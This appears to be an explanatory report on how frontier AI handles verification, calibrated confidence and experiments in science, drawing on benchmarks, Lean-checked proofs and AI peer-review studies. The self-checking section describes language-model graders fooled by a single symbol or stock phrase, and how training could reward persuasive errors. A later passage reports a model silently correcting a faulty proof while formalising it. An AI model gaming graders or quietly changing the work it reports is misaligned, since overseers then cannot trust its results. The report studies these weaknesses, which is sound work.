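# Verification, calibrated confidence and hands-on execution as weak points of frontier AI in scientific work

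## What frontier AI does in science and where the three weaknesses lie

Scientists now use general-purpose AI systems at most stages of research, to search the literature, write analysis code, propose hypotheses, plan experiments and, in a few laboratories, run them. In mathematics, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. In chemistry, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system in charge of measurements in a self-driving laboratory, where automated equipment runs experiments chosen by software and returns the results to it. The system submitted measurement jobs, interpreted the data, flagged failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants, within limits set by people. Scientific American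 reports a similar project in biology, in which an OpenAI model designed and revised experiments for a robot-run laboratory built by Ginkgo Bioworks.

Frontier AI has progressed faster in some fields than in others, and the difficulty of checking results probably explains much of the difference. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can verify a candidate answer in mathematics quickly and at almost no cost, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Without a quick, inexpensive check, a scientist has to judge whether a result is right, how far to trust it and whether the apparatus was working. Frontier AI is weak in all three areas. Verification means checking whether a result is correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate at which the statements prove true. Hands-on execution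 means carrying out an experiment, from reading the raw evidence to handling samples and noticing faults.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word or part of one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, but as of late 2026 newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have replaced it.

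An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as code, databases or instruments, whereas a model on its own can only answer. The model requests an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the outcome as new text, and the model picks the next action. That software, called the harness, gives the agent its tools, instructions and limits, including how many steps it may take and how much text it may process. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that a test score measures the whole system, not the model alone, because the same model can do better or worse when its available commands change.

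Reasoning effort is how much a model computes before it answers. Current models write out intermediate reasoning first, and users can often choose how much, from low to maximum. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 models, a report on their safety and performance, gives results as a curve across effort levels instead of a single number. This is the right practice because a model can fail a task at its default setting and pass it two settings higher, and a reader who sees only one of those scores will draw the wrong conclusion.

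### How an expert-level evaluation works

Every evaluation needs tasks and a ground truth, the correct answer used to score the output. The ground truth is easy to establish for multiple-choice questions, because the experts who write them also mark the right option. Research questions rarely have one right answer, and a response may run to several pages and combine a sound method with an error in the last step.

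The usual solution is a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an open-ended answer. For *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to write problems that a PhD researcher might meet during a project and would need at least three to five hours to solve. Each problem came with a ten-point rubric, and at least two other experts reviewed it. An answer needs seven points to pass. In one chemistry task, about a family of dyes called phthalocyanines, an answer earns a full point for explaining why the traditional one-step synthesis gives chemists little control over certain positions in the molecule, half a point for mentioning the limitation vaguely, and nothing for missing it.

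Experts cannot grade thousands of such answers by hand, so Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as a language-model judge, a model that grades another model's output, and had it apply the expert rubric. They found no meaningful difference between its grades and those of human graders. Still, OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), which announced the test, says that a rubric with many parts is less objective than checking one final answer. The developers also discarded or rewrote problems that OpenAI's internal models solved, which probably biases the test somewhat against OpenAI's models.

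Ground truth can come from sources other than an expert's judgment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) drew it from laboratory archives. It gave agents the records that existed when a real laboratory faced a decision, withheld the decision, and turned it into 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task. The laboratory may have chosen badly, in which case a better idea scores worse. For LifeSciBench, a set of life-science tasks, OpenAI accepted either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts. A simulation is another option, because whoever writes it knows the truth exactly.

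### From exams to research

GPQA is a multiple-choice science test that PhD-level experts designed so that the answers could not be found with a web search. When it appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and experts scored 70%. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%, according to Wang and colleagues. The leading models now all score in the nineties, which leaves almost no room for improvement, so the test can no longer rank them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of the questions, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.7%.

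FrontierScience, which OpenAI released on 16 December 2025, is well known for the gap between scores on its two halves. The Olympiad half contains problems in the style of the international science olympiads, each with a short answer such as a number or a formula. GPT-5.2 solved 77% of them, but it passed only 25% of the tasks in the Research half, which are graded with rubrics. Raising the reasoning effort from low to the highest setting improved both scores but did not close the gap. Gülen reports in *GPT-5.2 surpasses expert PhD baseline with 92% science score* that the Olympiad score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% and the Research score from 18.2% to 25.2%.

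Newer models have since beaten those research scores. In August 2026 *Apodex 1.1* (2026), the technical report of a general-purpose model and agent system of that name, listed 33.9% for GPT-5.5, 38.0% for Meta's Muse Spark and 55.0% for a July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Apodex 1.1 scored 55.0% as a single agent and 63.3% when it could split the work among several. The jump calls for some caution because Apodex worked with tools, and OpenAI had published the 60 research tasks eight months earlier, so later models may have been trained on them. The pass mark of seven points also exaggerates small differences. Apodex's average rubric score rose only from 6.7 to 6.9 points between its two modes, but five more of the 60 answers passed.

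Other tests suggest that frontier models still do much better on exams than on research problems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), scores 93.5% on GPQA Diamond but 23.4% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics. In *ScienceArena* (2026), the strongest models reached scores equivalent to a gold medal in physics, chemistry and biology olympiads. In *FrontierMat* (October 2026), however, GPT-6 Astra got 53.7% of the available score on problems from current materials research.

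However, none of these numbers measures the three weaknesses separately. Each FrontierScience task is a self-contained text, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test leaves out experimental systems in the physical world, so a model could pass all 60 research tasks and still accept readings from a faulty instrument.

### One measurement, three weaknesses

One laboratory problem involves all three weaknesses. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asked agents to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts heat. A heater warms the front of the plate, air cools the back, and thermometers record the temperatures. The agent adjusts the conductivity in a simulator of a heated plate until the simulated temperatures match the measured ones. It then reports the best-fitting value and a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. It starts with one experiment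 and may design four more.

The plate exists only in a second, more detailed simulation, so the true value is known exactly. The agent's own simulator sometimes lacks a piece of the physics. In one case the plate contained a glued joint that slowed the heat, but the simulator assumed a solid plate. The best fit looked nearly perfect, but its conductivity was 12% too low. The remaining misfit had a regular pattern and reached about 25 times the thermometer noise, a clue that experienced experimenters look for.

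In another case the material conducted heat better as it warmed, while the simulator treated conductivity as constant. The task asked for the value at room temperature, 0.70 watts per metre per kelvin. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 heated the plate strongly in every experiment, so its fits gave the conductivity of a hot plate, and it reported 1.2. This failure of verification was avoidable, because a straight line through Opus's own two fits, extended to zero heating, gives 0.71. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a test on simulated copies of real laboratories, found the same problem in Opus 5.5, whose most common experimental error was to accept a mechanism without a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

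Testing predictions did not expose the bad fit. In every run where the simulator lacked some of the physics, the current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra predicted an unseen measurement to within their stated range, even when the reported conductivity was wrong. A wrong constant can produce good predictions when other errors in the simulation compensate for it.

Opus estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.80 to 1.75. The range is wide but still excludes the true value. Coverage is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value, and it should be about 95% for ranges stated with 95% confidence. When physics was missing from the simulator, Opus 5.5 at its default effort had 62% coverage, and in 81% of its misses the range was narrower than the error. The newest models did far better in the same November 2026 study, with 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra reported 0.70 for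 the warming plate, with a range from 0.68 to 0.72. It had added experiments in which the plate hardly warmed, so the simulator's false assumption did not distort the estimate.

The weakness in hands-on execution takes some imagination here, because the benchmark's thermometers have random noise and no other fault. Suppose the front one has worked loose and reads one degree too low. Once the temperatures have settled, the conductivity is

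k = qL / ΔT,

where q is the heat flowing through each square metre, L the thickness and ΔT the temperature difference between the two faces. A plate 5 millimetres thick that carries 1,000 watts per square metre should show a difference of 7.1 degrees. The loose thermometer makes it 6.1, and the conductivity comes out as 0.81, or 16% too high. Repeating the experiment gives 0.81 again. Gentle heating makes matters worse if the error stays at one degree, since the same degree is then a larger part of a smaller difference.

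A person at the bench might see the dangling wire, or measure a reference plate of known conductivity. An agent that receives only a column of temperatures can't see the wire, and it will ask for a reference plate only if it suspects the thermometer. Zhu and Cai list the difficulties that physical equipment adds for an agent: uncertain sensing, actions that miss their target, wear, and consequences that can't always be undone. Many of these arise in a wet lab, which handles physical samples and liquids. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, describes ordinary work there as dealing with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

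The weaknesses also make each other worse. If an agent doesn't check its fit and reports a wrong value with too narrow an uncertainty range, nobody has a reason to recheck it, whereas an error marked as uncertain can do little damage because somebody will look again.

### What would make a weakness persistent

A weakness is persistent if it remains despite new model generations, more reasoning effort and better tools. A failure that disappears with more reasoning effort can be fixed by paying for more compute, and one that disappears when an engineer adds a tool was partly caused by the harness.

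Coverage with missing physics rose across generations, from 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 56% for Sonnet 5.5, both at default settings, and Fable 5.2 nearly eliminated the shortfall. More effort also helped some models a lot. Opus 5.5 went from 62% to 97% at its second-highest setting, where it wrote about 47,000 tokens per task instead of 3,500. But long reasoning is not enough by itself, since the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per task by default and reached only 38%.

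Tools and instructions helped less. Weston and colleagues had already given the models diagnostics, including one that looks for patterns in the misfit, but most models still went wrong. Advice to widen the ranges had no effect. Giving Opus a paragraph that explained Astra's strategy cut its typical error 2.5-fold but raised its coverage by only four percentage points, because its ranges narrowed as its errors shrank.

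By this standard, overconfidence on the heat problem is not persistent. The two best models avoid it at default effort, and Opus can avoid it at higher effort. This conclusion covers one kind of measurement on a simulated plate, so it would be rash to extend it to a cell culture.

The harness can also understate a model's ability. At maximum effort, 33 of Opus's 198 runs hit a limit on the text they could process and ended without an answer, which counted as a miss. Doubling the limit for those runs raised coverage on the tasks with missing physics from 93% to 99%.

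## What it takes to check a result

In the heated-plate experiment, looking at the fit could not rule out a wrong conductivity. A useful check must give a different outcome when the result is wrong. Verification is any procedure that uses such a check to accept or reject a result. It can mistakenly reject a right result, which wastes work, or accept a wrong one, which is usually worse because other people then build on the error. A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong results that it accepts.

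In self-verification, a model checks its own output without outside evidence, for instance by rereading a derivation. A second model, from the same company or a competitor, can do the checking instead. An external verifier, such as a proof checker, a code run or a measurement, gives a result that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. Mixed cases are common. When an agent writes and runs tests for its own program, the result comes from running the code, but the agent chose the tests, and badly chosen tests can let a broken program pass.

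### The argument against self-checking

The case against self-checking has three premises. A model reviews its work with the same knowledge and blind spots it had when it produced the work. An error that seemed plausible when the model wrote it will still seem plausible when the model rereads it. Training rewards answers that persuade a grader, which favours errors that are hard to spot. If all this is true, a model's approval of its own result gives a scientist almost no new evidence that the result is correct.

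Early experiments supported that conclusion. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning by reviewing it, and recommended outside feedback from code runs, search engines and calculators. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models had trouble finding errors but could fix them once shown the faulty step. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) summarized similar work, in which models missed mistakes even in simple and unambiguous cases. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, but the distinction between finding an error and fixing it is still useful.

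The evidence for shared blind spots has become stronger since then, and it now includes models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported that the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 75% of the time would have been correct about 98% of the time.

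Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the exact number may not hold for newer models.

Only one of these studies, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), examined checking itself. It had models judge their own solutions, solutions from their own model family and solutions from other families. Models tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. Across 108 pairings of a solver with a checker from another family, the checker was more likely to accept wrong solutions the more its own solutions resembled the solver's. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from being checked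 by a model from another family. A scientist can therefore reduce shared blind spots by choosing a checker unlike the model that did the work.

Checking a step is often easier than inventing it, and a model that misses a flaw on one reading may catch it on the next, so the premise that a plausible error will always look plausible is weaker. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) uses this by training a verifier to read each proof eight times and accept it only if it passes all eight readings. The verifier reached an F1 score of 82.1 out of 100, well above GPT-5.5 at very high reasoning effort. F1 penalises both accepting flawed proofs and rejecting correct ones.

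Training can also make a model judge its own work more strictly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a proof-writing model that could fix problems a separate verifier pointed out, but judged its own proofs less rigorously than the verifier did. The model was therefore trained to write a self-assessment after each proof, and the verifier scored both the proof and the honesty of the assessment. The model gets the highest reward by finding and repairing its errors before it submits. INSAIT, a research institute that published a large collection of expert-graded AI proofs, reports that models are approaching human experts at judging whether a proof is correct.

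A recent case supports this. On 20 November 2026, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which another mathematician had been reading for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with help from AI models. A human had made those errors, however, so the models did not share a blind spot with the author.

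Checking a model's proof with a second model has failed in at least one well-known case. In February 2026 OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the work included exchanges with ChatGPT for verification. Expert feedback overturned one attempt that OpenAI had been confident in, though at least five others looked likely to be correct.

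The premise about persuasion has the least evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader is a language model, anything that fools it earns a reward. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) collects examples in which a single symbol, or a generic phrase for introducing an argument, raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. The rate was 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. These are older judges, and their mistakes show that training could reward persuasion, but not how much this has shaped current models. The problem also doesn't arise when a proof checker or a code test does the grading, because persuasive wording doesn't raise the score.

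The argument therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion. An ordinary model checks its own work leniently, but special training or a checker unlike the model can help. The benefit depends on how often the checker accepts wrong results, and on whether they are the same ones the previous checker accepted.

### How much a weak checker is worth

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 results, of which 300 are right. A checker passes 95% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones. It accepts 285 right results and 315 wrong ones, so only 47.5% of the accepted results are right. In general,

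share right after the check = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f),

where r is the share that was right beforehand, t the share of right results that the checker passes and f its false acceptance rate.

A second checker with the same two rates raises the share to about 66% if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it adds nothing. Real pairs of models probably fall between these two cases.

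| Check | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| One checker | 285 | 315 | 47.5% |
| Two, with identical mistakes | 285 | 315 | 47.5% |
| Two, where the second passes 80% of the wrong results left by the first | 271 | 252 | 52% |
| Two, independent | 271 | 142 | 66% |
| One, with false acceptance cut to 5% | 285 | 35 | 89% |
| Eight, independent, all must accept | 199 | 1 | 99% |

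False acceptance matters much more here than false rejection. A checker that passed every correct result but still accepted 45% of the wrong ones would raise the share of accepted results that are correct only to 48.8%. That share also depends on how many results were correct before checking. If 100 of the 1,000 results were correct instead of 300, as may happen with speculative hypotheses, 19% of the results accepted by the original checker would be correct.

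The bottom row describes an idealized version of the eight-reading rule from *AdvancedMathBench*. This version rejects a third of the correct results, and its 99% figure assumes that the readings are independent, which isn't true of eight readings by the same model.

The 45% false acceptance rate is invented but not absurd. *Checking the Checkers* cites a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. If a checker with those rates screened the 1,000 results, 52% of the ones it accepted would be right. Another checker in the review, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. At those rates, 93% of the accepted results would be right, but 118 good results would be rejected. However, the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted and may have been easier to catch than a model's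 own errors.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has an external verifier, Lean, that almost never accepts an incorrect proof. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for stating and proving theorems, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013. Its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier theorems.

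On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge made the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's model Claude. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so there was no paper to read. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

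Nobody could have refereed the proof in a day by reading it. The communities instead worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days earlier in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

The first is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Buzzard's example of a statement that is easy to get wrong is Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural-looking version in Lean makes the claim for all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still process the false statement, although nobody could prove it. The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because other people had put the statement into Mathlib, Lean's shared library, long before there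 was a proof to defend, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that project.

The next question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did. The third question is whether the code proves the intended statement. Two independent tools confirmed that it does by comparing the theorem Alpöge's code proves with the one in Mathlib and finding them identical.

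That leaves the possibility of a bug in Lean. To exclude it, the communities ran the proof through Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical guarantee, assuming set theory, that they accept no false proof. Independent checks, which are so hard to get from language models, are fairly easy to get here because unrelated programs are unlikely to share a bug that lets the same false step through.

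This precaution is reasonable. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) describes a bug in how Lean extracted pieces of a text. Lean's logical definition made a certain piece empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The security firm used this contradiction to write a "checked" proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. Lean's kernel was sound, and the list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one, that the compiler can be trusted. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

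A Lean certificate also doesn't show that an accompanying written proof is correct, though readers tend to assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof, so the certificate was sound even though the written argument was still wrong.

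Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function to control the answer, but the corresponding Lean theorem requires five, so Lean has not confirmed the lemma as printed. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that a reader who wants to reuse an intermediate result must check it separately.

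Formal checking used to be far too laborious for most research, but AI has changed that. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof took months to verify, and that Claude, working largely on its own, produced a complete computer-checked version in 11 days. Running the check still takes powerful hardware. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the 13 million lines, so he compiled them on a borrowed one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

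### The 722 manuscripts

AI can produce proofs faster than anyone checks them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow, and says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts that to $100 to $1,000 per result. At that price OpenAI can afford frequent failures, and the model did fail often, since OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and the manuscripts cover only 372.

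Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard's count in November was similar, with some Lean code for around 45% of the papers. But for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have been misled. For an earlier and much smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company helped formalize the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness.

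By mid-November OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues had also counted 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics. These numbers are weak evidence of the final error rate, because mathematicians had only begun to read the papers.

An error in one uncertified paper could also undermine others that depend on it. One of the most important results in the release is a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by early October. If each of the three papers had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have a 73% chance of being correct.

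Even with a full certificate, people still have to check that the definitions behind the formal statement are correct. Mathlib does not yet contain every concept used in modern mathematics, so a statement may need thousands of lines of new definitions. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because its statement is short and the definitions it needs already existed.

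### Checks that cost an experiment

Outside mathematics, no kernel can certify a result. In fields that rely on simulation, a computer can rerun the work, but somebody has to decide what a correct run looks like. PaperBenchX, a test in which agents repeat published computational experiments in specialist software, gives an idea of the work involved. Experts with doctorates spent more than 1,000 hours on the experiments and scoring rules for its 93 tasks, about ten hours per task, according to *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* (黄, 2026). They had to carry out each experiment themselves first, which is possible only when the answer is already known.

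Results are even harder to check in biomedicine. Zitnik describes the feedback that an AI system gets from laboratories and clinics as sparse, delayed and noisy, and a line of work may run for days to months. In mathematics and program search, systems have improved bounds on decades-old problems by generating huge numbers of candidates and scoring them all by computer. A laboratory can't do that if scoring each candidate takes a week and uses up a batch of cells.

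Experiments can also be wrong. Suppose an experiment detects 80% of true effects and wrongly confirms 5% of false hypotheses, which are conventional targets when scientists plan a study. Testing all 1,000 results from the earlier example would confirm 240 right ones and 35 wrong ones, so 87% of the confirmed results would be right. If the weak model-based checker screens the results first, the laboratory would run only 600 experiments and confirm 228 right results and about 16 wrong ones, so 94% of the confirmed results would be right.

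A poor checker can therefore be useful for screening results before a better one tests them. In this example, it saves 400 experiments and loses 12 true findings. But 315 of the remaining 600 experiments would test wrong results. A mathematician with a fast proof checker could reject these quickly, but a biologist might spend years on them. Cutting the first checker's false acceptance rate from 45% to 5% would reduce the number of wrong results tested to 35.

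The calculation assumes that errors in the experiment are unrelated to the model's errors. That is reasonable when people design the experiment, but less so when the model that proposed the hypothesis also chooses the controls and interprets the data. If the model overlooked a competing explanation, it may well omit the control that would have revealed it. The measurement will then confirm the wrong hypothesis, even though it comes from outside the model.

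## How well models find errors in scientific work

Testing how well a model finds errors requires scientific work whose errors are already known. It also requires measuring both recall, the share of the known errors that the model finds, and precision, the share of its objections that are right. Some tests report only recall, even though a useless checker that objects to every sentence would have perfect recall.

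### Errors that authors have admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduces SPOT, a test built from 83 published papers containing 91 real errors, each serious enough to cause a correction or a retraction. Candidate errors came from withdrawn preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticize published work. Son and colleagues kept an error only if the paper's own authors had acknowledged it and a reader could spot it without outside data.

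The models of that time did badly. OpenAI's o3 had the best recall, 21.1%, but only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with a recall of 10.1%. Results also varied between runs. By a slightly different count, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in an average run but 37.8% in at least one of four runs, so a single run gave a partly random selection of the errors it could find. Within four runs, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors.

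o3 raised some false alarms because it lost track of what was in a long paper. In one materials paper, it wrongly reported a contradiction between the best acid concentration, given as 0.006 to 0.016 molar, and the 0.2 molar used in the experiments. The higher figure was the acid's concentration before the chemists added it to the mixture.

The scoring may have understated precision, because SPOT counts an objection as false unless it matches an admitted error, and papers can contain other mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers. People examined 316 of its objections and found 263 to be genuine, a precision of 83%. But experts who checked the objections to two of SPOT's papers found only one genuine error that the authors had not admitted, a wrong unit, so the low precision of the 2025 models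 was probably mostly real.

In June 2026 Google reported much higher scores on part of SPOT in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026). The test used the 26 mathematics and computer science papers with errors in equations or proofs, which contained 29 such errors in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass, and the Paper Assistant Tool, built on the same model, found 89.7%. The tool divides a paper into segments, gives the harder ones more computation, and has a separate agent examine each segment with access to the full paper. It then searches the web to check for invented references and merges the agents' reports. In a paper on Banach spaces, Gemini by itself accepted a false claim, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

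The 21% and 90% figures, from a year apart, are not directly comparable. The older figure includes the duplicated images, and Google's grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while SPOT's was stricter. On equations, o3 had already reached 62.6% with four attempts. The retractions are also public, so a newer model may have been trained on some of them. The gain from 55.2% to 89.7% is firmer evidence because both scores used the same papers, grader and underlying model.

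Jayaram and colleagues give no precision for those 26 papers, but they do report what authors thought of an earlier version, which reviewed more than 4,700 submissions to two computer science conferences before the deadlines. Of the 733 authors who answered the survey at the machine learning conference ICML, 35.4% said it had found theoretical errors that took over an hour to fix, but only 64.8% judged its feedback mostly or entirely factual. Such feedback is still useful to an author with a week left before the deadline, but its errors would be less acceptable if the tool decided which papers to reject.

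### Planted errors and missing sentences

Researchers can also plant errors in recent papers and keep clean copies to measure false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into 30 preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to a cited conclusion that had been reversed. All the preprints appeared after the models' training data ended.

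The table gives the share of planted errors that the main systems found. "Brief" instructions were one sentence asking for a referee report, and "detailed" instructions were hundreds of lines on what to check. Skepthical, the team's own reviewer, combines models from three companies with compulsory checks by software.

| Reviewer | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
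| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Brief | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Brief | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | Brief | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | Detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Brief | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | Detailed | 70.6% | 76.7% |

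The choice of model matters a great deal. GPT-5.5 and Gemini differed by about 50 percentage points on the same brief request. Surprisingly, Opus found fewer errors with tools than without them when given the brief request, because it simply read the paper and replied. With tools and detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers and caught 91% of the numerical errors there, compared with 79% for the same model without tools.

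The agent had access to an archive of preprints but never opened a cited paper to check the citation. Skepthical, which has to open cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned enough of that literature to detect wrong attributions without opening the papers.

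For most systems, less than 10% of the objections to the clean copies were clearly false. Mathematical objections were false more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning among the frontier systems. A physicist who gets such an objection therefore has reason to redo the algebra before changing the paper.

Models find planted errors more easily when the error is visible in the text than when it is an omission. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting sentences. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort found 71 of them in June 2026. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, which is a reader's main protection against selective reporting. No system flagged its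 absence. A checker can notice a missing sentence only if it knows what a paper of that kind should contain.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, and GPT-5.5 made 512 comments while finding 71 errors. Many of the other comments may have been valid, since the original papers had their own flaws. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found almost the same recall (71.6%) for a reviewer based on GPT-5.5 on a different set of papers. None of these three tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current recall may well be higher than 70 to 80%.

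### Judging an answer without the key

A checker often sees only a short answer to a scientific question. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested this case with 755 questions about perovskites, a family of crystals used in experimental solar cells. They computed every correct answer, such as the median efficiency of a certain group of devices, from 45,441 experimental records. The open-weight model Qwen3-14B then answered each question in six set-ups, five of which included a search of the literature or a database. Of its 4,530 answers, 20.4% were right.

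Claude Opus 5.5 judged each answer under three conditions: with the computed answer, with the passages the answering system had retrieved, and with only the question and the answer.

Raw agreement with the truth is misleading here. Since 79.6% of the answers were wrong, a judge that rejected everything would be right 79.6% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

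where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement to expect if the judge accepted the same number of answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

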